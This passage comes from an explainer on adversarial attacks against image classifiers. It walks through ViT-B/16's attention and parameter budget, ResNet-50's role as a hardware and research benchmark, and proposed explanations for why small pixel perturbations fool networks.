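
This example uses three tokens and invented vectors. Each query and key has four numbers, so √d = 2. Each value has two numbers to keep the table small.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
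|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Patch A | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Patch B | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 10) |

The products of the class token's query with the three keys are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by 2 gives 0, 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The class token's output is therefore 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10), or about (6.7, 2.4). The other two rows follow the same way.

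| Output for | Weight on class token | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | (6.7, 2.4) |
| Patch A | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | (2.1, 2.1) |
| Patch B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | (1.1, 7.9) |

The class token's output now consists mostly of information from patch A. If the patches had different pixels, the queries and keys would change, and so would the attention weights. A convolution, by contrast, combines its inputs with the same weights for every image.

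ViT-B runs 12 such calculations in parallel in each layer. Each calculation, called a head, has its own matrices, which produce queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The layer joins the 12 outputs into 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token and multiplies them by another matrix, W_O. Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads so that a layer could draw different information from different places instead of blending everything into one average.

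Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the dot products from growing with d. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For d = 64, typical dot products would be around 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes the gradients extremely small. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to 1.

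Each head computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights per image. With 12 heads per layer, that is about 5.6 million across all 12 layers. These weights are not stored parameters. The network works on image patches because treating each of the 50,176 pixels as a token would require about 2.5 billion weights per head.

### Layer normalisation, GELU and the MLP

Each encoder layer consists of self-attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token separately. Both have a residual connection around them, as in ResNet, and layer normalisation (LN) in front:

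z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

Nothing follows the additions. The gradient formula for pre-activation ResNets therefore holds here too, with 24 additions in the 12 layers.

**Layer normalisation.** *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) proposed computing the mean and variance within a single example instead of across a batch. ViT-B rescales each token's 768 values with their own mean and standard deviation, then applies a learned γ and β as batch normalisation does. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Doubling all four would give the same result. Layer normalisation computes its statistics from the input at test time, just as in training, so an attack that changes the input also changes the statistics, as it does with group normalisation.

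The MLP expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the nonlinear function GELU, and reduces the result back to 768. It uses the same weights for all 197 tokens. Vaswani and colleagues note that this is equivalent to two convolutions with filters of width 1. ResNet-50's bottleneck blocks also use 1×1 convolutions, but they narrow in the middle, while the MLP widens.

**GELU**, the Gaussian error linear unit, comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input:

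GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

GELU gives 0.84 for x = 1, −0.16 for x = −1 and −0.004 for x = −3. It is almost the same as ReLU for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones, but it has no sharp corner at 0 and can output small negative values. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had an error rate of 7.89% with GELU and 8.16% with ReLU.

After the twelfth layer, the network normalises the tokens once more, computes the class scores from the class token, and discards the 196 patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens, as ResNet-50 does with its 49 positions. They got poor results at first but traced them to the learning rate, and after adjusting it they found the two methods about equally accurate.

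The whole calculation is differentiable, including the cutting into patches. FGSM and PGD therefore run on ViT-B without any changes.

### Where the 86 million parameters are

One encoder layer has about 7.1 million parameters, two-thirds of them in the MLP. The second term in each matrix calculation is the bias, a learned constant that the layer adds to each output.

| Part of one encoder layer | Calculation | Parameters |
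|---|---|---|
| Two layer normalisations | 2 × (768 + 768) | 3,072 |
| Queries, keys and values, all heads | 3 × (768 × 768 + 768) | 1,771,776 |
| Output matrix W_O | 768 × 768 + 768 | 590,592 |
| MLP, first layer | 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 | 2,362,368 |
| MLP, second layer | 3,072 × 768 + 768 | 2,360,064 |
| Total | | 7,087,872 |

The full network adds little to the 12 encoder layers:

| Part of ViT-B/16 | Calculation | Parameters |
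|---|---|---|
| Patch projection | 768 × 768 + 768 | 590,592 |
| Class token | 768 | 768 |
| Position embeddings | 197 × 768 | 151,296 |
| Encoder layers | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final layer normalisation | 768 + 768 | 1,536 |
| Linear classifier | 768 × 1,000 + 1,000 | 769,000 |
| Total | | 86,567,656 |

The total matches the parameter count of PyTorch's *vit_b_16*. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give 86 million, which is consistent with the count without the classifier (85.8 million). ViT-B/16 has 3.4 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and needs 4.3 times as many multiply-adds (17.56 billion against 4.09 billion). The MLPs account for 64% of ViT-B/16's multiply-adds, while comparing queries with keys and averaging the values accounts for only 4%.

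### What the names mean

The B in ViT-B/16 stands for Base, the smallest of three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined (the others are Large and Huge). The 16 is the width of an image patch in pixels. A larger number means fewer tokens and less computation. Using a larger image increases both, because the patch size stays the same.

| Model and image size | Image patches | Tokens | Attention weights per head | Parameters | Multiply-adds |
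|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 224×224 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 50 | 2,500 | 88.2 million | 4.41 billion |
| ViT-B/16, 224×224 | 14 × 14 = 196 | 197 | 38,809 | 86.6 million | 17.56 billion |
| ViT-B/16, 384×384 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 577 | 332,929 | 86.9 million | 55.48 billion |

ViT-B/32 has slightly more parameters than ViT-B/16 because its patch projection takes 3,072 values instead of 768, but it is less accurate. PyTorch's *vit_b_32* weights reach 75.9% accuracy, while those for ViT-B/16 reach 81.1% with a similar training recipe. ViT-B/32 is closer to ResNet-50 in the amount of computation it needs.

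A network trained on 224×224 images has only 196 position embeddings for image patches, too few for a 384×384 image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues arrange the embeddings in their 14×14 grid and interpolate the grid to 24×24, much as one enlarges a picture. They then usually continue training at the new size. Papers that give only the name "ViT-B" do not specify the patch size or the resolution.

### How information travels in the two networks

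| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of positions | 56×56 after the stem, 7×7 at the end | 14×14 throughout |
| Values per position | 64 after the stem, 2,048 at the end | 768 throughout |
| Reach of one layer after the stem | neighbouring positions | the whole image |
| Weights that mix positions | fixed after training | computed from each image |
| Input to the classifier | average over 49 positions | the class token |

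ViT-B can combine information from any two image patches in its first layer. In the 2015 version of ResNet-50, no value can depend on both the left and right edges of the image until the eleventh of the 16 blocks, where the receptive field first exceeds 224 pixels.

Every convolution in ResNet-50 is local and translation equivariant. According to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, only the MLPs in ViT-B have these properties, and the two-dimensional layout of the image is used only to cut the patches and interpolate the position embeddings. If an object moves 16 pixels to the right, the same pixel values appear one patch further along, where the network adds a different position embedding. ViT-B has to learn during training that this is still the same object, which is one reason vision transformers need more data or stronger augmentation than convolutional networks.

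### What researchers found inside trained networks

A ViT can mix information from across the whole image in its first layer, but in trained ViTs only some of the early attention heads do so. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured each head's reach as the average distance between image patches, weighted by the attention weights. The lowest layers contained both local heads and heads that covered most of the image, while in the highest layers all heads were global. The features from the most local heads resembled those of a ResNet's early layers, and the resemblance fell steadily as the heads' reach grew. ViTs therefore learn something like convolution, along with global features that a ResNet's early layers cannot compute.

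Most of the networks in that study were trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images. When trained on ImageNet alone, the Large and Huge models did not develop local heads in their lowest layers, but ViT-B/32 still did. The amount of data a model needs to develop these heads therefore seems to depend on its size.

The training recipe also affects how far attention heads reach. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT of 2.4 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The most local head had a reach of at most 0.024 of the image diagonal when they used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and at least 0.210 when they didn't, whatever other augmentation they used. If the same holds for larger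 models, which they did not test, two ViT-B/16 checkpoints with equal accuracy could differ in how locally their early layers attend.

Raghu and colleagues also compared whole layers, using a score of how similarly two layers represent the same set of images. Early and late layers were much more alike in ViTs than in ResNets. The lower half of a ResNet's layers matched only about the lowest quarter of a ViT's, so the ResNet needed more layers to reach a comparable representation. The ResNets in these comparisons followed the BiT design and had mostly trained on JFT-300M, so the exact proportions may not hold for an ordinary ResNet-50.

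Residual connections explain much of the similarity between ViT layers. Removing them from one block in the middle of a ViT lowered performance by 4% and left the layers before the block with little similarity to those after it. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the class token passed through the first half of the network nearly unchanged while the patch tokens changed a lot. In the second half, the pattern reversed. This is consistent with early layers identifying what is in each part of the image and later layers combining that information in the class token.

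Because of these connections, a patch token in the last layer still resembles the image patch it came from, more closely than a position in ResNet-50's last stage resembles the pixels at the same location. How the network reads out its answer also contributes to this difference. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to classify from the average of its tokens, as a ResNet does with its positions, the tokens kept much less information about their location.

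*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that large, sufficiently trained ViTs use a few tokens from uninformative background areas to store information about the whole image. These tokens have unusually large values and keep little detail about their own patches. The paper's remedy is to train the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, to store this information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the large values to a small set of neurons and reports comparable results from redirecting those neurons' output to an extra token in an already trained network.

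Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found that the stored information probably comes from the class token. They examined DINOv2-L/14, a 24-layer ViT trained without labels. The affected patches first took in an unusual amount of information from the class token, peaking at layer 15. Their values grew sharply from about layer 17, and soon afterwards the class token began to draw heavily on them. When Ma and colleagues blocked all attention from patch tokens to the class token, the average ℓ2 norm of the affected tokens fell from 523 to 124, while that of other tokens fell by about a tenth. This is convincing evidence that the class token plays a causal role in that model. ViT-B/16 has the same pathway from class token to patches, but it is smaller and usually trained with labels, so the effect may be weaker or absent.

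## Why did these two models become standard, first as benchmarks and then as targets?

ResNet-50 became a standard because it offered most of the accuracy of the deepest ResNets at about a third of the computation. ViT-B followed once researchers learned to train it without a private collection of 300 million images. Both had free weights and well-known accuracies, so researchers who needed a network to attack mostly picked the ones others were already using.

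### The affordable ResNet

Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 3.57% on the test set. Their entry was an ensemble that combined the predictions of several residual networks, up to 152 layers deep, so ResNet-50 alone did not achieve this result. The team also used residual networks to win that year's ImageNet detection and localisation contests, and the detection and segmentation contests on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with every object outlined. Other researchers could therefore expect a ResNet trained on ImageNet to be useful as the first part, or backbone, of systems for other tasks.

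Most of them didn't need 152 layers. The table lists the computation that Kaiming He and colleagues reported for three depths and the accuracy those depths reached under a 2021 PyTorch training recipe (described below).

| Layers | Multiply-adds per image (2015 design) | Accuracy with the 2021 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8 billion | 80.9% |
| 101 | 7.6 billion | 81.9% |
| 152 | 11.3 billion | 82.3% |

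Adding enough layers to triple ResNet-50's computation raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. PyTorch tuned the training recipe on ResNet-50, and the deeper networks would gain slightly more with their own settings, but the improvement from adding layers would still be small. Using the 34-layer ResNet instead would save almost no computation, since it needs 3.6 billion multiply-adds. VGG-19, a leading network from the year before, needs 19.6 billion.

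By 2021, researchers typically used ResNets as the default network in a study or as the baseline for a new design, according to *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021). The paper described ResNets as the "gold-standard architecture" of numerous publications.

### A yardstick for hardware

Chip makers also adopted ResNet-50 as a benchmark. NVIDIA described it as a frequent "performance proxy" for training and inference (running a trained network), but warned that one convolutional network for images cannot represent speech, translation or recommendation. The company wrote this to introduce MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite that covers several kinds of work. MLPerf's first training round still used ResNet-50 for image classification.

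The training test in MLPerf, which the MLCommons consortium runs, measures how long a system takes to train a network to a fixed accuracy. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists the ResNet-50 target as 75.90% on ImageNet. In the "closed" division, every entrant must train the same model, so that differences in time come from the hardware and software. Each entrant repeats the run several times, discards the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest, which still leaves an uncertainty of roughly 2.5% for image benchmarks. A test like this needs a model that stays the same for years, and a more accurate model would not improve it.

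ResNet-50 is no longer in the MLPerf training suite. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Reference Implementations* lists it in version 4.0 (submission deadline May 2024) but not in version 4.1 (October 2024). The results page gives version 4.1 as its last appearance, but both sources show it was gone by version 5.0. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* now describes the training workloads as language models, text-to-image generation and recommendation.

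ResNet-50 lasted longer in the inference suite for edge devices, which run a model close to where the data is produced. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still includes ResNet-50 v1.5 in version 5.1 of that suite, from 2025. Entrants may use lower-precision arithmetic as long as they keep 99% of the reference accuracy of 76.46%, or about 75.7%.

For version 6.0 of the suite, MLCommons (2026) replaced another old vision model, the object detector RetinaNet, with YOLO11, citing RetinaNet's declining use and few recent updates. The same argument could apply to ResNet-50, whose design is two years older. So ResNet-50 is no longer the general benchmark for hardware makers that it was in the late 2010s, though attack researchers have been slower to move on from it.

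### New recipes for an old network

ResNet-50's accuracy has risen by almost five points since 2015 with hardly any change to the network. Wightman and colleagues trained the standard architecture to 80.4% at 224×224 pixels, with no extra data and no second network to learn from. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) breaks down a similar improvement step by step, starting from the library's older weights, which scored 76.13%.

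| Change to the recipe | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Larger batches and a smoother learning-rate schedule | 0.36 |
| TrivialAugment (one random distortion per image) | 0.31 |
| 600 passes through the data instead of 90 | 1.80 |
| Random erasing, label smoothing, mixup and CutMix | 0.90 |
| Tuned weight decay | 0.53 |
| Training on 176-pixel crops | 0.16 |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | 0.25 |
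| Resizing test images to 232 pixels instead of 256 | 0.22 |
| Several augmented copies of each image | 0.18 |
| Total | 4.73 |

Longer training seems to account for the largest share of the improvement, but the PyTorch team cautions that this number is misleading, because more passes would have helped the old recipe much less. The extra passes help because the augmentation keeps changing the images, so the network doesn't see the same picture 600 times. The team also notes that repeated experiments risk fitting a recipe to the validation images, and it used cross-validation and tests on other architectures to limit the problem.

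Two of these changes directly affect attacks. Label smoothing trains the network to put about 90% of the probability on the true class instead of 100%. Since the gradient of the cross-entropy loss fades as that probability approaches 1, a network trained this way may give PGD a more usable gradient, regardless of how robust it is. The change in resizing affects how much of the photograph reaches the network. A central crop of 224 pixels covers 77% of a square photograph resized to 256 pixels, and 93% of one resized to 232. Attacks on the same photograph in two papers may therefore start from different input images.

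PyTorch warns that its default weights may change between versions, and other libraries offer more checkpoints. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes a ResNet-50 trained with another recipe on 224-pixel images and tested on 288-pixel ones.

### ViT-B needed more data, then a better recipe

When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B and their other models on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation (measures that stop a network from memorising its training data), the models were a few points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. The researchers attributed this to the transformer's lack of built-in locality and translation equivariance.

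They tested this explanation by training ViTs and BiT-style ResNets on random subsets of different sizes from Google's JFT-300M, with the same settings throughout. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's output using a few ImageNet images per class. ViT-B/32, which takes slightly less compute to run than ResNet-50, did much worse than the ResNet with 9 million training images but better with 90 million or more. Because the subsets came from one collection, the amount of data probably caused the reversal. The exact amount at which ViT-B/32 overtakes ResNet-50 probably depends on the regularisation, which the team deliberately left unchanged.

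The next table gives ImageNet accuracy after different kinds of pre-training, which means training on a first dataset before a final round on ImageNet. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the 79.9% result, using the gaps of 2 and 4 points that Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported.

| Model | Pre-training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k only (1.3 million images) | about 78% |
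| ViT-B/16 | self-supervised: predicting hidden image patches | 79.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised, on a larger dataset | about 84% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k (14 million images) | 85.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | JFT-300M (303 million images) | 87.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | JFT-300M | 88.6% |
| BiT-L, a very wide 152-layer ResNet | JFT-300M | 87.5% |

The final round used images larger than 224×224 for the ViTs, so these figures are not directly comparable with ResNet-50's 76.13%. The gap between ViT-L/16 and BiT-L is tiny, and lower computation was the stronger argument for the transformer. Pre-training ViT-L/16 on JFT-300M took 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 9,900 for BiT-L. In a more controlled comparison, ViTs needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same average performance on five datasets.

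Few laboratories had JFT-300M, so ViT-B became a practical baseline only when someone trained it well on public data. Touvron, Cord and colleagues did so in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), which introduced DeiT. Their DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B/16. It reached 81.8% accuracy at 224×224 pixels using only ImageNet-1k, after less than three days of training on one machine with eight GPUs. The improvement came from heavy augmentation, including mixup, CutMix, random erasing and repeated copies of each image. The paper also introduced a version that learns from the predictions of a convolutional network, a technique called distillation.

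The newer ResNet-50 recipes use several of the same training techniques as DeiT, and *ResNet strikes back* shares two of its three authors with DeiT. DeiT-S, a smaller version with about 22 million parameters, reached 79.8% accuracy, while the ResNet-50 in *ResNet strikes back* reached 80.4% with 25.6 million. At this size, most of the accuracy difference that people had attributed to architecture came from the training recipe.

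In robustness comparisons, a difference in training recipe can easily look like a difference in architecture. PyTorch's ViT-B/16 has 81.1% accuracy, only 0.2 points from ResNet-50 with its newer weights. With the older ResNet-50 weights, the gap is 5 points, and the training recipe has little in common with ViT-B/16's.

ViT-B then spread beyond classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. Its image encoders included ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and a modified ResNet-50. Self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, also used ViT-B. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) trained it to reconstruct images with three-quarters of their patches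 hidden. After a final round of training with labels, it reached 83.6% accuracy using only ImageNet-1k. These ViT-B models share a design but have different weights, so a perturbation computed on one may not work on another.

### Why attackers chose the same two

Researchers writing an attack paper need a target with known weights, and the weights of both models are free to download. PyTorch lists the ResNet-50 file at 97.8 MB. With the weights on their own machine, researchers can compute the exact gradient with respect to every pixel. A commercial image-recognition service would return only scores or labels, might limit queries, and could change its model without notice.

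Attacking these models also takes little computation. Ten steps of PGD on 1,000 images require 10,000 gradient calculations. If the backward pass to the pixels takes about as much computation as the forward pass, the total is 82 trillion multiply-adds for ResNet-50 and 351 trillion for ViT-B/16. A processor that sustains ten trillion a second would need about 8 seconds for the first and 35 for the second. Researchers can therefore try dozens of variants of an attack on such models and repeat each one with different random starts.

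Researchers can catch mistakes by comparing the accuracy they measure for these models with the known figures, a check they don't have with a less familiar network. If a downloaded ResNet-50 scores 60% on unaltered images instead of 76% or 81%, something is wrong with the preprocessing, and any attack results from that set-up are unreliable.

Researchers probably keep using the same models mainly because it makes their results comparable. Someone who proposes a new attack has to show that it beats older ones, which have published numbers on ResNet-50. Using the same model is the easiest way to make the comparison, and each paper that does so gives later researchers another reason to do the same. They also tend to reuse the rest of the set-up. Wang and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 as common practice, and their 1,000 test images come from an ImageNet-compatible set that many earlier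 studies used.

Testing on both models is also an easy way to cover two families of architecture. An attack that works on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 evidently doesn't depend on convolution or self-attention alone. And because other systems reuse the two designs as backbones or encoders, a weakness found in them might carry over to products. This last reason applies only to systems that keep the public weights, because an attacker can then compute gradients through their own copy of the encoder. If a company has retrained the encoder, the attack becomes a transfer attack, which is much less certain to work.

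### How the habit looks in 2026

Wang and colleagues review more than a hundred transfer attacks in their benchmark and compute the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 unless they specify otherwise. The targets include four convolutional networks (including ResNet-50), four vision transformers and five defences.

In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) studied a defence that sharpens an image before anyone attacks it. They computed single-model attacks on each of two surrogates, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and tested them on the other 17 models of an 18-model collection. For targeted attacks, they used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

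The two models were also the ImageNet targets in a recent white-box study. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) asked whether attacks with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes, still succeed when no single colour value may change by much. Their other ordinarily trained targets were two more ResNets, ResNet-18 and the wider WRN-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

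Researchers also use ResNet-50 to test attacks that don't involve pixel budgets. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) used an image editor to change the background, weather or surface colours of a photograph until a classifier failed. Their targets ranged from ResNet-50 to state-space models, a newer family that processes image patches in sequence. They added a ViT-B for their transfer tests.

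### Attacked often, but unusually weak?

A model can appear in hundreds of attack papers just because it is convenient. To show that it is unusually vulnerable, researchers would have to run the same attack with the same budget on many models and find that it is among the least robust.

White-box attacks show little sign of this. With an ℓ1 budget of 20, Shirian and colleagues' three attacks fooled ResNet-50 on 86% to 90% of the images it had classified correctly, and ViT-B/16 on 64% to 76%. Their ordinarily trained CIFAR networks were fooled at rates of 89% to 97% with a budget of 4. The images and budgets differ, so these rates can't be used to rank the networks, but they do show that other ordinarily trained classifiers also fail on most images, not just the two standard targets.

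The results for ResNet-50 are different under query-based attacks. Song and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones, allowing each at most 100 queries per image. The table gives the success rates of three of the earlier methods on six ordinarily trained models.

| Target | AdvFlow | DIFAttack | MCGAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.6% | 46.7% | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 5.8% | 17.2% | 49.4% |
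| Swin-Base (transformer) | 4.1% | 23.9% | 23.8% |
| DeiT-Base (transformer) | 5.9% | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| Vision Mamba-Small (state-space) | 8.1% | 26.5% | 32.1% |
| MambaVision-Base (state-space) | 3.4% | 17.2% | 20.9% |

All three methods fooled ResNet-50 most often, by a wide margin. DIFAttack and MCGAttack learn in advance from surrogate classifiers, which may explain part of the margin if the surrogates resemble ResNet-50 more than they resemble a state-space model. But AdvFlow doesn't learn from surrogates in this way, and it still succeeded more than twice as often on ResNet-50 as on any of the other five classifiers.

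The low attack success rate on ConvNeXt, which is also convolutional, shows that convolution alone does not make ResNet-50 easy to fool. But ConvNeXt is a much later design with a modern training recipe, and the comparison does not separate the effects of design, size and recipe. The results suggest that ResNet-50 is easier to fool than newer ordinarily trained models when the attacker has few queries. However, one attack, AdvFlow, succeeded slightly more often (22.6%) on an older, adversarially trained Inception network than on ResNet-50. DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture as ViT-B, ranks in the middle of the newer models.

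### What the habit costs

If researchers develop and test attacks on the same few models, they will tend to keep the ideas that suit those models. Wang and colleagues' review sorts transfer attacks into six classes, one of which alters the forward or backward pass to fit the surrogate's architecture. A method that depends on ResNet-50's shortcuts, for example, has to be redesigned for a network without them. When the team ran the published attacks under the same conditions, some failed to beat established baselines, and the team concluded that earlier comparisons may have been unfair. The common use of ResNet-50 had not prevented this, because papers that share a surrogate can still differ in the number of steps, the strength of the baselines or the choice of targets.

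Two models can also agree by accident. For their ℓ1 version of APGD, Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest limit on the change to any single colour value that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The limit was 4/255 for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but it ranged from 2/255 to 16/255 on the CIFAR networks, and the team ruled out a universal value. Someone who had tested only ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 might have recommended 4/255 for all networks.

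Some patterns appear only when several models are examined together. Liang and Pun extracted the fine detail of an image with an edge filter and measured its cosine similarity to adversarial perturbations. Cosine similarity is 0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. For perturbations from a single surrogate, the similarity was close to zero. When they averaged the perturbations from ten models, the magnitude of the similarity rose to about 0.2, which is far above chance for vectors with 150,528 entries. Liang and Pun built their defence on this relationship, and they would have missed it if they had examined only ResNet-50 or only ViT-B/16.

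The choice of a standard model can even shape the test data. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 difficult photographs. The photographs are unaltered, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. The team discarded every candidate that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, so that ResNet-50 scores close to zero and any other model looks robust by comparison. The filter also lowers the scores of networks that make the same mistakes as ResNet-50 more than the scores of networks that make different ones. If a ViT-B beats a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, some of its lead comes from how the images were selected. Comparing two models that were not used in the filtering is safer, though still not neutral if one of them is a close relative of ResNet-50.

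Finally, the pair represents less of computer vision than it did in 2020. YOLO11, the detector that MLCommons chose for its 2026 benchmark, is a convolutional network with attention added, so it is neither a pure convolutional network nor a pure transformer. Many current systems answer questions about images or locate objects in them, instead of sorting whole images into 1,000 fixed classes. ResNet-50 and ViT-B remain good models for studying how attacks work because so much is known about them, but claims about vision systems in general should be tested on other models too.

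## Why can a tiny change defeat both models?

A change too faint to notice can defeat both ResNet-50 and ViT-B because an attack moves each of the 150,528 colour values slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, and the effects add up. Researchers do not agree on why training leaves networks so sensitive to these coordinated changes. The main proposed explanations, which apply to any architecture, are the networks' nearly linear behaviour, the size of the input, and patterns in the images that predict the class but are easy to alter.

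### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation on a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are w, a perturbation δ changes the score by

w · δ = Σ_i w_i δ_i

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε changes the score most by choosing δ = ε · sign(w), which changes it by ε‖w‖₁. If all n weights have the same magnitude m, this equals εmn. For n = 150,528 and ε = 4/255, the score changes by about 2,361m.

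Suppose instead that each value moves up or down by 4/255 at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is εm√n, or about 6.1m. The coordinated change is √150,528, or about 388, times as large, although no single value moves further. For comparison, if colour values varied independently between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, scores would typically lie within about 97m of their average. Real colour values are correlated, so 97m is only a rough guide.

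Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments fit this account. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% with a budget of 0.25. Extreme nonlinearity, an earlier explanation for adversarial examples, can't be the cause in a linear model. Training with random noise also protected against FGSM much less than adversarial training did. One type of MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random noise of the same size, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

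The linear explanation is weaker when extended from linear models to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks that, like ReLU networks, are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. It found that an image and its FGSM version usually lay in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crossed more regions than a random direction did. The paper's conclusion that this falsifies the linear explanation seems too strong, because the slope may change little from one region to the next. But the result does help explain why PGD fools ResNet-50 so much more often than FGSM does.

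### Does a larger image make a network easier to fool?

Vulnerability grows more slowly with the number of input values, n, than the formula εmn suggests, according to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). The formula suggests growth in proportion to n, but standard initialisation gives a neuron smaller weights when it has more inputs, to keep its output at a steady size. With m = 1/√n, the coordinated change becomes ε√n. The table shows both versions for ε = 4/255.

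| Image size | Input values (n) | Change if m stays fixed | Change if m = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 48m | 0.87 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 2,361m | 6.1 |
| 384×384 | 442,368 | 6,939m | 10.4 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with √n, to a first approximation, in whole networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs. The proof assumes that:

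- the weights have mean 0 and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights in the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, regardless of the weights;
- signals pass through each layer at most once, and every pixel has equivalent paths to the output.

These assumptions describe a network before training. The theorem doesn't cover ResNet-50 even before training, because residual connections violate the assumption about weights. ViT-B departs further from these assumptions because it has residual connections, GELU, and attention weights that depend on the image.

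The team therefore also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels across by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew with √n, and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

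Larger images don't have to make a network more vulnerable. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies. A classifier can average each block back to one pixel and be as robust as the best classifier for the original digits. The equivalent ℓ2 budget is b times as large, because each change now appears b² times. In the paper's experiments, ordinarily trained classifiers became easier to fool as the digits grew, while adversarially trained ones followed the theorem. The added vulnerability seems to come from ordinary training rather than image size itself.

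The content of the images also matters. Shafahi and colleagues compared classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, with classifiers for MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

The same paper proved that some classification problems allow no robust classifier at all. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either already misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

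1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, relative to images spread evenly over all possible pixel values. At ε = 6.09, the ℓ2 size of changing every colour value by 4/255, the formula gives a guarantee only if U is below roughly 10^103. But if a class used just half the range of each colour value, U would be at least 2^150,528, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about photographs. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, Shamir and colleagues (2019) raise a similar objection to such arguments, that natural images might all lie far from the class boundary even if most points in the class's region lie near it.

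### Features that predict the class but break easily

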